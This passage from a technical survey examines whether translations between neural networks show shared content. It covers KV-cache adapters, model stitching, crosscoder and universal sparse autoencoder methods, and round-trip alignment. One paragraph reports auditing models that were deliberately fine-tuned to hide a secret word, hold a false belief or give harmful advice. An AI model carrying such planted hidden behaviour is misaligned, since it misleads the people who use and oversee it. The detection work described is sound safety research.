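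Those rows of the table also make a swapped-cache control less necessary for dense transfer, because a receiver that never sees the mathematics problems couldn't reach 91 percent accuracy unless the cache conveyed them. When the receiver can see the question, the source of the gain is much less certain. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 44.2 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, although Chen and colleagues list the 8-billion-parameter sender at only 49.2 percent alone. The adapter was trained on worked solutions to similar problems, so it may have made the receiver reason more carefully regardless of what the sender's cache contained.

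A test with two copies of Qwen3-4B supports the distinction. Chen and colleagues zeroed all but 10 of the cache's 288 KV groups. When the receiver had the question, accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 91.7 to 88.3 percent, and keeping 10 random groups worked equally well. Without the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups and recovered only when most of the cache was present.

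Their experiment with three models raises the same doubt about training. Two senders each read one of the documents needed to answer a HotpotQA question, before anyone had asked it. The receiver then got the question and both translated caches. With 8-billion-parameter senders and a 4-billion-parameter receiver, 56 percent of the answers exactly matched the reference answers, compared with 36 percent when the receiver read all the documents itself. The caches can't hold more information about the documents than the text does, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the form of the evidence matters. But the adapter had trained for 5,000 steps on questions from this dataset, and the receiver that read the documents had no such training.

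In Liu and colleagues' results, the choice of sender hardly affected the receiver's score. For the Llama receiver, the average score was 62.7 with Qwen as the sender, 62.2 with Gemma and 62.0 with Llama. For the other two receivers, the best and worst senders differed by 0.2 and 1.7 points. With text messages, the gap was 3.6 to 3.9 points for every receiver, and the largest sender was always the best. Perhaps all three models encode a short passage well enough for the adapter, or much of the score may come from the receiver's own evidence and the adapter's training on answers. Swapping the senders' caches between questions would distinguish these explanations.

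Lee, Song and colleagues' results suggest more clearly that something specific to the sender can carry over in translation. Llama answers 71.7 percent of questions about medical abstracts correctly when it reads the abstracts itself, and 68.7 percent when it uses Qwen's translated cache. It answers only 44.3 percent correctly with Gemma's cache, close to Gemma's own score of 42.3 percent. Gemma's cache seems to lack information that the other two models keep, which no translator could restore.

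### What the training loss preserves

Most of these adapters learn partly or wholly from the receiver's output. The loss is

−Σ log p(yₜ | earlier words of the answer, prompt, translated cache),

where yₜ is the t-th token of the desired answer. Two translated caches that lead to the same answer have the same loss, however much else they differ in. If every training question asks for a date, an adapter that drops all the names pays no penalty. A connector trained this way can therefore succeed on its task without the two systems sharing much content.

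How much content survives translation depends on how varied the training task is. Liu and colleagues train only on the answers to questions. Dery and colleagues train the receiver to continue ordinary web text, where almost anything in the earlier part may help to predict a later word, so dropping content does more harm. Even so, their loss doesn't require the translated cache to match the receiver's own. When they added a term that did, prediction got worse for the same amount of training. In one direction, the loss was 3.63 with the term at full weight and 3.41 without it.

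Their adapters also change the content they translate. With enough training, translating a model's cache into the shared space and back gave better predictions than the original cache, which could not happen if the round trip returned the same cache. The adapters are large enough to do extra computation. In one comparison, the largest set had 645 million parameters and served two models of 200 million parameters each. Lee, Song and colleagues found a similar gain with their translators. When Llama answered questions about a passage using Qwen's translated cache, its answers overlapped more with the correct ones (0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it read the passage itself (0.44).

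Training first on reconstruction should protect more of the content, and Chen and colleagues' results on unfamiliar tasks suggest that it does within one family of models. The 4-billion-parameter receiver scored 64.6 percent on MedQA when it wasn't given the question, only 1.7 points less than when it was, although the task training had included no medical questions. This is indirect evidence that the reconstruction phase helps, because they didn't test an adapter trained without it.

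Less of the content carried over between model families. When Mistral-7B sent its cache to Qwen3-4B, removing the question lowered MedQA accuracy from 62.0 to 41.0 percent. Without the question, dense transfer did better than Mistral's text messages on the three kinds of task used to train the adapter and worse on the three others.

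## Does a translation that works show that two systems hold the same content?

A cache adapter can help a receiver answer questions while carrying over only part of what the sender represented. Yet researchers have often treated a successful translation as evidence that two networks hold the same content. The usual test is stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. They joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, and found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, which was trained to recognise objects.

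### From a working network to similar representations

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed stitching into a general test:

1. Train networks A and B separately, then freeze their weights.
2. Keep A's layers up to layer ℓ and B's layers after it.
3. Put a simple connector s between them. For image networks this is usually a linear map that mixes the channels at each position in the picture.
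4. Train only the connector, so that the combined network gives the right labels.
5. Compare the combination's error on test data with B's own error.

The difference is the stitching penalty:

penalty = minₛ L(B after ℓ ∘ s ∘ A up to ℓ) − L(B),

where L is the error on the task.

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and could stitch them at every layer with at most about 3 percent extra error. On ImageNet, networks trained without labels could supply the lower layers of a network trained with labels, though accuracy fell by up to 5 percent. Lower layers from a network trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000. The researchers concluded that successful networks learn much the same representations.

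Bansal and colleagues preferred this test to CKA because it disregards differences that don't matter to the task. Adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with other representations, but a connector can discard the added coordinates. For one pair of networks, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers while the penalty never exceeded 3 percent. The disadvantage, which they acknowledged, is that the result depends on the task. Because a powerful connector could learn the task by itself, they kept it linear and checked that an untrained sender gave a high penalty, especially in later layers.

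The test assumes that networks with very different representations can't be stitched. Theory supports the converse, that similar representations can be stitched. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching by a measure of similarity related to CKA. That result doesn't settle whether dissimilar representations can be stitched too, but in *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found reason to suspect that they can. In small image networks, they connected late layers of the sender to much earlier layers of the receiver and still got high accuracy. They suggested that the connector produces a representation that differs from the one the receiver normally uses at that layer but leads to similar results.

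### Networks that rely on different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the assumption with networks whose cues they controlled. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that every 0 was on red, every 1 on green, and so on, which made either colour or shape enough to identify the class. They trained networks on four variants of these pictures and stitched them before the first main block of layers. They trained and tested the connector on the pictures in which colour and digit were fully correlated. The table gives accuracies in percent.

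| Sender or receiver trained on | Useful cue | Alone | Sending to the digit network | Receiving from the digit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with matching colours | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| Digits with random colours (the digit network) | Shape | 97.8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| The same pictures, labelled by colour | Colour | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Plain coloured squares | Colour | 68.6 | 99.9 | 98.5 |

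The early layers of the network trained on coloured squares raise the digit network's accuracy from 97.8 to 99.9 percent, and the digit network's early layers raise the other network's accuracy from 68.6 to 98.5 percent. By the usual criterion, each network would therefore have a better representation than the other, which is impossible. Stitching the digit network to itself also improves its accuracy, which means the connector does more than align two sets of coordinates.

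Early layers may still hold both colour and shape, even if the network later uses only one. Smith and colleagues therefore connected a network trained on coloured squares to a receiving network trained on grey digits, which had scored 99.0 percent on digits. They trained and tested the connector using only coloured squares. The combined network scored 100 percent on colours at every layer they tried, although the pictures contained no digits for the receiving network to recognise.

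An untrained sender also reached 100 percent in this experiment, because random layers keep plain colours apart. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the trained sender had learned, a problem that Bansal and colleagues' control would have exposed. Smith and colleagues argue that the untrained sender's success strengthens their case, since the receiver's later layers accept any well-separated groups of vectors. The control can show that training the sender mattered, but not that the two networks learned the same cues, because both can benefit from training while learning different ones.

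A translation can work even when the sender isn't a network. Smith and colleagues generated one random vector for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and made examples by adding a little noise. They then trained connectors to feed these examples into an ImageNet classifier at different depths. Accuracy stayed below 5 percent when the connector fed into the first or second block, but reached 96.6 percent at the third block and 100 percent beyond it. The classifier's own accuracy on photographs is 76.1 percent. Smith and colleagues attribute such successes to clustering. In a similar test with a digit classifier, doubling the spread of the noise lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 96.0 percent.

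Their most striking example is weaker evidence of shared content than it looks. They connected a network trained on photographs (the sender) to one trained to identify ten bird species from pictures of their songs (the receiver), and had the combination classify ten kinds of object. It got 88.4 percent right when they stitched before the receiver's final layer, compared with the receiver's 78.0 percent on birdsong. But that final layer is a matrix W with ten rows. If those rows are linearly independent, a connector S can make WS equal any matrix with ten rows. The combination can therefore be any linear classifier of the sender's features, so its success there depends only on the sender. Accuracy was 75.6 percent when they stitched one block earlier and 15.4 percent at the first block.

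Stitching can also create a wrong correspondence. Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier in two and rejoined the halves with a connector, which they trained on labels moved up by one, so that the right answer for a picture of a 7 was 8. When the cut was at a later layer, the stitched network was as accurate on the new labels as the original had been on the old ones. Both halves came from the same network, so leaving the states unchanged would have been a perfect translation. The connector instead learned to turn the state for a 7 into one that the second half classifies as an 8.

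### How a connector can succeed without matching content

In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) explains these failures with the behavioural null space, the set of directions in which a network's state can change without affecting its behaviour. A connector can use information from the sender's null space, even though that information has no effect on the sender's own behaviour. It can also leave out the natural variation in the receiver's null space, because the receiver gives the right answer without it.

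A small example shows both. Network A tells 0s from 1s by shape. Its state has one coordinate for shape (1 for a 0, −1 for a 1) and one for background colour (1 for red, −1 for green), and its output is the first coordinate alone. Network B identifies the background colour. Its first coordinate is 2 for red and −2 for green, and its second records how light the shade is. B's output is also its first coordinate. Now train a connector from A to B to identify colours:

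| Picture | A's state | A's output | Connector's output | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on red | (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 0) | Red |
| 0 on green | (1, −1) | 1 | (−2, 0) | Green |
| 1 on red | (−1, 1) | −1 | (2, 0) | Red |
| 1 on green | (−1, −1) | −1 | (−2, 0) | Green |

The combination is always right, but its answer depends entirely on the colour coordinate, which never affects A's output. The connector also gives B only two states. B's own states for red pictures might include (2, 0.7) and (2, −0.4), and the connector replaces them all with (2, 0). If every 0 were on red and every 1 on green, a connector that used shape would score just as well, and we couldn't tell from accuracy which cue the connector had used.

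The successful translation shows that A's state contains the colour in a form that a linear map can extract, and that B's later layers can turn the result into the right answer. It doesn't show that A uses colour, or that A's state contains everything that B's does.

Grant measured how few dimensions a connector needs to transfer behaviour. Small recurrent networks, which update a single 128-dimensional state vector with each new token, received between 1 and 20 tokens and had to produce the same number of responses. A connector limited to 2 dimensions transferred this behaviour almost perfectly, whereas a more restrictive method needed about 4. The connector replaces the receiver's whole state, so it only has to supply one workable state for each outcome.

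The connector has less freedom if it is trained to match B's vectors, as the fitted linear maps described earlier are, instead of the task's labels. Errors then count even in coordinates that B ignores, so a strict match can penalise differences that have no effect on B's behaviour. The connector can also still predict B's vectors from information that A never uses.

### Testing what the sender cannot distinguish

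Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, add a test of what each network treats as the same. They call it a test of forward and backward compatibility. "Backward" here means going from the sender's state back to the inputs that could have produced it, and has nothing to do with exchanging sender and receiver. The procedure is:

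1. For each training picture x, start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's state for the new picture x′ nearly equals its state for x. The relative difference, ‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ / ‖A(x)‖, must be small.
2. Run x′ through the complete receiver and record its output or its internal states.
3. Train the connector to reproduce these from the sender's state for x′.
4. Test the combination on ordinary pictures and measure how closely its class probabilities match the receiver's own.

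The sender represents x′ and x almost identically. If the receiver also treats them alike, its response to x′ is a good training target, and the connector learns the usual translation. If the receiver depends on something the sender discards, x′ may lack it, in which case the connector learns from misleading targets and does badly on ordinary pictures. The targets must come from the receiver because the correct label is the same for x and x′, so training on it wouldn't expose any disagreement between the two systems.

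Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into one receiver, a CIFAR-10 classifier. The senders were the receiver itself, a copy trained from another random start, a network that learned its features without labels, and a network trained on pictures with a coloured pixel that revealed the class. The last network did little better than chance on ordinary pictures. Under standard stitching, even this network appeared highly similar to the receiver in deep layers, including when the connector was trained to match the receiver's vectors. Under the new test, its similarity quickly fell to chance.

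They also marked each class with pixels that neither network had seen during training. To measure how much a connector relied on these pixels, they moved the pixels to the wrong classes and recorded how much the agreement fell. Standard connectors learned to use the pixels, while the new procedure greatly reduced this reliance and often eliminated it.

These results show that the test catches known differences, but the meaning of an intermediate score is less clear. Similarity also fell faster for two networks that differed only in their random start than for a network stitched to itself. This could reflect a real difference in what the two networks ignore, or erratic responses to artificial pictures unlike anything they were trained on. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to pictures were more similar to one another, which is consistent with each ordinary network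 having its own blind spots. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of true similarity, and they tested only image classifiers.

The test can still miss a cue that the sender encodes but doesn't use. In the example above, any picture that gives A the state (1, 1) must have the shape and colour that A records for a 0 on red. B therefore classifies it as red, and the connector that reads colour passes the test. The test compares what the networks have discarded by the chosen layer, so it doesn't show whether A's later layers use what remains.

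### Swapping only the parts that affect behaviour

Grant's method, Model Alignment Search (MAS), deals with unused information directly. It learns one orthogonal map for each network, up to a scale factor, that separates the directions affecting behaviour from the rest. It then replaces only the first group in a receiving state. For two networks with states of equal size, the new state of B is

h_new = Q_B⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A].

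Here h_A is A's state for one input and h_B is B's state for another. Q_A and Q_B are the learned maps, and D is a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. B continues from the new state, and the swap succeeds if B then behaves as A would have after A's input.

Training includes swaps from A to B, from B to A, and between two states of the same network. The same-network swaps rule out the connector in the example. Moving the colour coordinate from one of A's states to another doesn't change A's answer, so MAS can't use colour as the part of A that matters. MAS also keeps B's natural variation. If B's state is (−2, 0.7), for a light green background, swapping in a value for red gives (2, 0.7) and leaves the shade unchanged.

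The score is the accuracy of the swaps on new data, in the direction that works worst. Grant used it to compare recurrent networks with transformers on the counting task. Their internal states were fairly similar by CKA and a related measure, but swaps between them worked poorly. Earlier research had found that the transformers recalculate the count from the previous tokens at every step, so changing one state doesn't change their count. Two networks can therefore score low even when both have the same information, if they store or use it differently.

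MAS can also test one kind of content at a time. Grant trained recurrent networks to repeat a number, to give its remainder after division by 4, or to round it to the nearest multiple of 3. Swapping a single number variable worked well within each network but less well between networks trained on different tasks, which suggests that these networks encode numbers differently. Grant also fine-tuned three language models with 1.5 billion parameters on toxic text and three on nontoxic text, as a proof of principle. Swaps worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic one.

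Even a perfect score doesn't show what the exchanged variable is based on. Suppose A and B in the example use the same output labels, with "red" and "0" both meaning class 0. Putting A's shape value into B's colour coordinate, at the right scale, makes B give A's answer every time. The reverse swap works too, so MAS finds a match although one network uses shape and the other uses colour. Grant also acknowledges that MAS isn't guaranteed to completely remove activity that is irrelevant to behaviour. And because MAS sets aside whatever doesn't affect the tested behaviour, it doesn't compare private content outside that task.

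### Stitching to build something that works

These objections don't apply when the aim of stitching is only to make parts work together. Bansal and colleagues suggested building new models from collections of trained components, and Athanasiadis and colleagues cite later systems that do this to balance accuracy against the amount of computation. For this purpose, the stitching penalty measures what the builder wants to know. A penalty of 3 percent means that replacing the lower layers adds 3 percentage points of error on the tested task, regardless of what the two networks represent.

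Using information the sender ignored may help a connector, but that information may stop being reliable. A connector trained on images where each digit has its own background colour could score perfectly by using colour alone, then fail when every background is grey. Builders should therefore test connectors on inputs where the likely shortcuts no longer work, such as digits with random background colours.

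## Do shared feature dictionaries misreport what two models have in common?

Stitching measures how compatible two networks' representations are, but it doesn't list the concepts they share. To get such a list, researchers usually start with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features. The method assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. A model can then hold more concepts than it has dimensions, because each input involves only a few concepts.

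Each feature j has a direction dⱼ, called its decoder vector. Given an activation vector h, an encoder assigns every feature an activation fⱼ, which is zero or positive, and the decoder adds up the active features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant vector.

Training reduces reconstruction error while keeping most activations at zero. Some versions add an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the activations. Others use a TopK rule, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Researchers then infer what a feature represents from the inputs that activate it most.

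Two autoencoders trained separately on two models would number their features in unrelated orders and might divide the same content differently. A shared dictionary removes the need to match features afterwards, but only by requiring both models to use the same ones. The features that appear common to both models therefore depend partly on how training enforces this requirement.

### How a crosscoder labels features

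Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Both versions process the same text, and an encoder turns their two activation vectors into a single set of feature activations. Each feature has two decoder vectors, bⱼ for rebuilding the base model's activations and cⱼ for rebuilding the chat model's. The loss is

E_base + E_chat + μ Σ fⱼ (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖),

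where each E is the reconstruction error for one model and μ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. A feature's label comes from the relative lengths of its two vectors:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)].

A value of 0.9 or more means "chat-only", 0.1 or less means "base-only", and 0.4 to 0.6 means "shared".

If only the chat model uses a feature, the feature's base vector should shrink to zero, because a nonzero vector would add to the penalty without reducing the error. The labels rely on the reverse inference, that a base vector of length zero means the base model lacks the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways this inference fails.

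### How the penalty invents differences

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a useful base vector. Suppose a feature has activation 1 and the concept contributes a vector of length 1.5 to the chat model's state and 0.45 to the base model's. Let μ be 1 and measure error by squared distance. The best chat vector has length 1, which leaves an error of 0.25 and adds 1 to the penalty, for a total of 1.25, compared with 2.25 without the vector. A full-length base vector would remove an error of only 0.20 and add 0.45 to the penalty. Shorter base vectors also add more to the penalty than they remove from the error, so the total is lowest when the length is zero. The concept is 30 percent as strong in the base model as in the chat model, but Δ is 1 and the feature counts as chat-only.

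This happens because the crosscoder's penalty adds the two lengths separately. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end would penalise √(‖bⱼ‖² + ‖cⱼ‖²). Next to a chat vector of length 1, the full base vector would then add only about 0.10 to the penalty, and training would keep it.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with two features, one for each model. Suppose a concept appears in both models on 10 texts, only in the chat model on 5 others, and only in the base model on another 5, always with activation 1 and decoder vectors of length 1. An accurate dictionary would have a shared feature for the first 10 texts and a separate feature for each model's other 5. A decoupled dictionary would have no shared feature, only one feature for each model.

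| Features for the concept | Dictionary entries | L1 penalty (μ = 1) | Activations across all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | 10 × 2 + 5 + 5 = 30 | 20 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 2 | 15 + 15 = 30 | 30 |

The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same penalty, so the loss doesn't favour the accurate one. The second also uses one fewer entry, which leaves room to represent something else.

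Minder and colleagues proposed replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of n texts, this rule keeps the nk largest values of fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖) and sets the other activations to zero. It doesn't penalise the length of a decoder vector directly, so it puts much less pressure on short base vectors. It also limits the number of activations, so it favours the accurate dictionary in the table.

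### Detecting the false labels

To check a chat-only feature, Minder and colleagues measured how well its chat vector explains the base model's activations. They found the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β fⱼ(x) cⱼ − h_base(x)‖²

over many texts x, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.45/1.5, or 0.3.

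Two variants of this ratio can be used to identify the cause. The error ratio replaces each model's activations with what remains after subtracting all the other features. Complete shrinkage makes this ratio high because the concept is still in the base model's activations but no feature accounts for it. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions instead. Decoupling makes this ratio high because other features reconstruct the concept.

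Minder and colleagues mainly compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer. They used 73,728 features, about 100 of which were active at a time. They repeated this with four other pairs of models, including a reasoning model and a medical model, each paired with the model it was fine-tuned from. The table shows how many features were labelled as specific to the fine-tuned model, and the percentage of these labels that were false because the ratio exceeded 0.6.

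| Fine-tuned model | Labelled specific, L1 | False, L1 | Labelled specific, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |

The L1 crosscoders therefore greatly exaggerated what fine-tuning had added. An auditor relying on them to find new behaviour in a fine-tuned model would waste time on features the base model already had. Both artefacts make shared content look specific to one model, so they can't explain a finding that two models agree.

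BatchTopK also found more features that really were specific. In the Gemma chat pair, 301 of its features had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for L1. But the last two rows don't show that its labels are reliable for narrower fine-tuning, because it labelled no features as specific there. In the medical pair, 13 of its features had ratios below 0.2, and the test based on vector lengths missed them all.

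The evidence for decoupling is harder to interpret. In the Gemma L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, each with one chat-only and one base-only feature, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two features fired mostly on different texts. The two models may represent those concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts, which would be a real difference between the models.

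A behavioural test supports the ratios. Minder and colleagues took the base model's state, added the chat vectors of selected features, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. They then measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. Over the first few words of an answer, adding every feature from either crosscoder closed 78 percent of the gap. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, the upper half closed 50 percent and the lower half 6 percent. The L1 crosscoder had captured the difference in behaviour but mislabelled the features, since ranking them by Δ failed to pick out the important ones, while ranking them by the ratios did almost as well as BatchTopK.

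Both crosscoders also missed much of the difference. Over whole answers, adding every feature closed 59 percent of the gap, and adding only the part of the chat model's state that the dictionary failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of it.

### When a joint dictionary misses small differences

BatchTopK itself favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a feature that lowers each model's error by 0.6, for a total of 1.2, over one that lowers the chat model's error by 1.0 and leaves the base model's unchanged. They tried giving each model its own budget of active features, which removes this bias. The crosscoder then labelled more features as chat-only, but more of them came from decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific features did not rise. For chat training, which changes a model broadly, the bias seems to help more than it hurts.

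Narrow fine-tuning is a harder case. If it shifts a state by a tenth of the state's length, ignoring the shift adds only 1 percent of the squared length to the error, and less on average if the shift is rare. A joint dictionary has little reason to spend features on it, even when it controls an important behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed *Delta-Crosscoder* for such cases. They reserve 80 percent of the dictionary for features that need not be shared, and add a loss on the difference between the fine-tuned and base states:

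‖(h_fine-tuned − h_base) − Σ fⱼ(cⱼ − bⱼ)‖²,

where the sum includes only the non-shared features. Shared features still help to reconstruct each model, but they can't absorb the difference between the two. To make that difference larger, both models also process answers that one or the other wrote to ordinary prompts.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models trained to have a known peculiarity, such as believing a false fact, hiding a secret word, or giving harmful advice. In all ten, they found a feature connected to the peculiarity by examining the texts that activated the feature and by adding or subtracting its vector in the model's states. An earlier crosscoder that sets aside some features as shared succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both counts for one version). The extra loss changed explained variance by only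 1 to 2 percentage points. A joint dictionary can therefore miss small real differences between models without noticeably affecting its reconstruction score.

Some of the ten successes were clearer than others. In one case, a model trained on number sequences had picked up a preference for cats. Adding or subtracting the feature had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, but it did have an effect when the prompt asked about favourite animals.

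A method built to find differences between models might find differences that don't exist. To check for this, Kassem and colleagues applied theirs to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each feature's two decoder vectors had almost the same length, with one vector's share of the combined length always between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but identical models produce identical states for the same text, so the difference loss had almost nothing to fit. Two models fine-tuned on different samples of ordinary text would be a stronger test, because their states would differ for reasons unrelated to any particular behaviour.

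Even a correctly identified feature may not represent content that only one model has. One test model had learned that bakers should preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake. Adding the direction for its cake feature to the base model made the base model's output support the claim too, so the direction had an effect even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may only have changed how readily the model uses that direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model uses differently.

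### Forcing separately built models to share features

Crosscoders usually compare two versions of one model. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, built a dictionary for three separately trained vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and an image classifier called ViT. Every model has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use the same list of 6,144 features. Each training step works as follows:

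1. Pick one model at random and encode its activations for a batch of images.
2. Use the resulting feature activations to reconstruct the activations of all three models, each with its own decoder.
3. Add the three errors and update only the chosen model's encoder and decoder.

Each decoder learns only to rebuild its own model's activations from that model's features, while each encoder has to produce features that all three decoders can use. This favours shared content, because a feature private to one model can lower only one of the three reconstruction errors. But the models don't have to activate the same features for the same image.

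More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three models. Equal frequency is weak evidence of agreement, since a feature could fire on 100 image patches in each model without any patch being the same. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also counted how often a feature fired on the same patch in all three models. For roughly the 100 most important features, 50 to 80 percent of activations coincided. Across all features, the figures were 27 percent for DINOv2, 33 percent for ViT and 34 percent for SigLIP. A few features fired only for DINOv2, mostly on perspective and depth, so the shared training didn't eliminate content specific to one model.

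Joint training may have changed the features. Only 23 to 38 percent of the universal features had a counterpart (cosine similarity above 0.5) in a sparse autoencoder trained on one model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training uncovers concepts that separate training misses, but the features could also be compromises that suit no single model especially well. The baseline used random vectors, whereas a second single-model autoencoder trained from a different random start would show how much dictionaries vary without joint training.

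SPARC (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2026) is stricter. It applies one TopK choice to all the models, so they must activate the same features for the same input. Because this rule guarantees shared activations, shared activations are not evidence that the models agree. A concept that only one model represents also takes up one of the K places in every model.

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) also takes sharing further, by applying the same encoder to every model's vectors after fixed random maps give them all 768 dimensions. A learned gate between 0 and 1 splits each feature's activation between a decoder shared by all models and a private decoder for each model. One loss term trains the shared decoder to reconstruct as much as possible by itself, and another encourages the models to activate the same shared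 features at similar strengths.

Zhu and Luo compared the methods on DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. The table gives the average R² for reconstructing each model's activations from its own features and from another model's.

| Method | What all models must share | R² from own features | R² from another model's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | Nothing | 0.71 | – |
| Universal Sparse Autoencoder | The list of features | 0.61 | 0.20 |
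| SPARC | The list, and which features are active | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gated bottleneck | The encoder and one decoder | 0.60 | Not reported |

All three shared dictionaries reconstruct each model less well than an ordinary autoencoder. Compared with the Universal Sparse Autoencoder, SPARC's stricter rule worsens reconstruction by a further 0.06 but doubles the score for translation between models. Some of that gain may not come from translation, because if the selection of active features depends on all the models, it already includes information about the target. A June 2026 audit, discussed in the next section, compares crosscoders and Universal Sparse Autoencoders with a third design, the Coupled SAE.

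Zhu and Luo compare the last column with the 0.54 their shared decoder reaches without the private decoders. But the shared decoder uses features computed from the same model's activations, so 0.54 doesn't measure translation.

The R² of 0.54 implies that the shared features' activations differ considerably between models, for example because some "shared" features mainly serve one model. If three models had identical shared activations for an image, the shared decoder would give the same vector for all of them. But the random maps leave the models' vectors in unrelated orientations, which in 768 dimensions means nearly at right angles. A single vector can explain at most a third of the variance, on average, of three vectors at right angles, so identical activations could not produce an R² of 0.54.

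Zhu and Luo's retrieval test, which added a fourth model, is consistent with this. They used one model's shared reconstruction of an image to search for another model's reconstruction of the same image among 5,000 candidates. The right one came first about 3 percent of the time, far above the chance rate of 0.02 percent but too rarely to suggest a common code. Giving more weight to matching activations made reconstruction worse, and giving more weight to the shared decoder's reconstruction made retrieval worse.

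## Does enforcing one kind of agreement secure the others?

Improving Zhu and Luo's dictionaries on one measure of agreement made them worse on another. This matters to anyone who can enforce only one kind of agreement and hopes the others will follow. Researchers without paired examples often enforce round-trip consistency, which doesn't need them.

### Perfect round trips with wrong translations

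A round trip can succeed even when the translation is wrong, as the cat and dog example in the first section showed. In the extreme case, T sends each of A's vectors to the opposite of the correct vector, and S undoes this. The round-trip error is then zero, but the cosine between each translation and the correct vector is −1.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, worked out how much freedom the round-trip loss leaves when both translations are linear and pass through K numbers. Let the columns of P_A be the K perpendicular directions in which A's vectors vary most, each of length 1, and define P_B in the same way for B. For any invertible K × K matrix R, the translations

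A to B: P_A R P_Bᵀ

B to A: P_B R⁻¹ P_Aᵀ

achieve the lowest possible round-trip loss. Their product is P_A R P_Bᵀ P_B R⁻¹ P_Aᵀ. Since P_BᵀP_B is the identity, R and R⁻¹ cancel and leave P_A P_Aᵀ, which keeps A's K main directions and discards the rest. With K = 100, R has 10,000 entries that can take almost any values.

Requiring the translated vectors to have the same covariance as B's own removes about half of this freedom. R must then stretch each direction by the right amount, but it can still include any rotation or reflection, which leaves 4,950 free parameters. If both clouds are Gaussian, comparing their distributions more closely can't narrow the choice of R further, because the mean and covariance determine a Gaussian completely. Irregular clouds leave fewer possibilities for R, as the quadrilateral example showed.

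Research on image translation reached the same conclusion years ago. *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (2018) applies the first section's reshuffling argument to images, and *AlignFlow* (2019) shows that the ambiguity remains even when the architecture makes every translation exactly invertible. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) reports that existing methods for translating between upright and rotated handwritten digits turn some digits into others. Such errors could do harm in medicine. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020) notes that unpaired translators can add false features to medical scans.

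Brito and colleagues constructed a counterexample for movement models like their own. Two data formats receive identical movements x, drawn from a standard Gaussian. Format 1's encoder multiplies x by a matrix P₁ that reorders the coordinates and flips some signs. It then shrinks the result slightly and adds noise. Its decoder undoes the multiplication and the shrinking. Format 2 does the same with another matrix, P₂. The reconstruction error, the round-trip error and the distribution of codes are the same for every choice of P₁ and P₂. But decoding format 1's code with format 2's decoder gives P₂ᵀP₁x, apart from the noise. If P₁ changes nothing and P₂ swaps the first two coordinates, the movement (2, 5) comes out as (5, 2).

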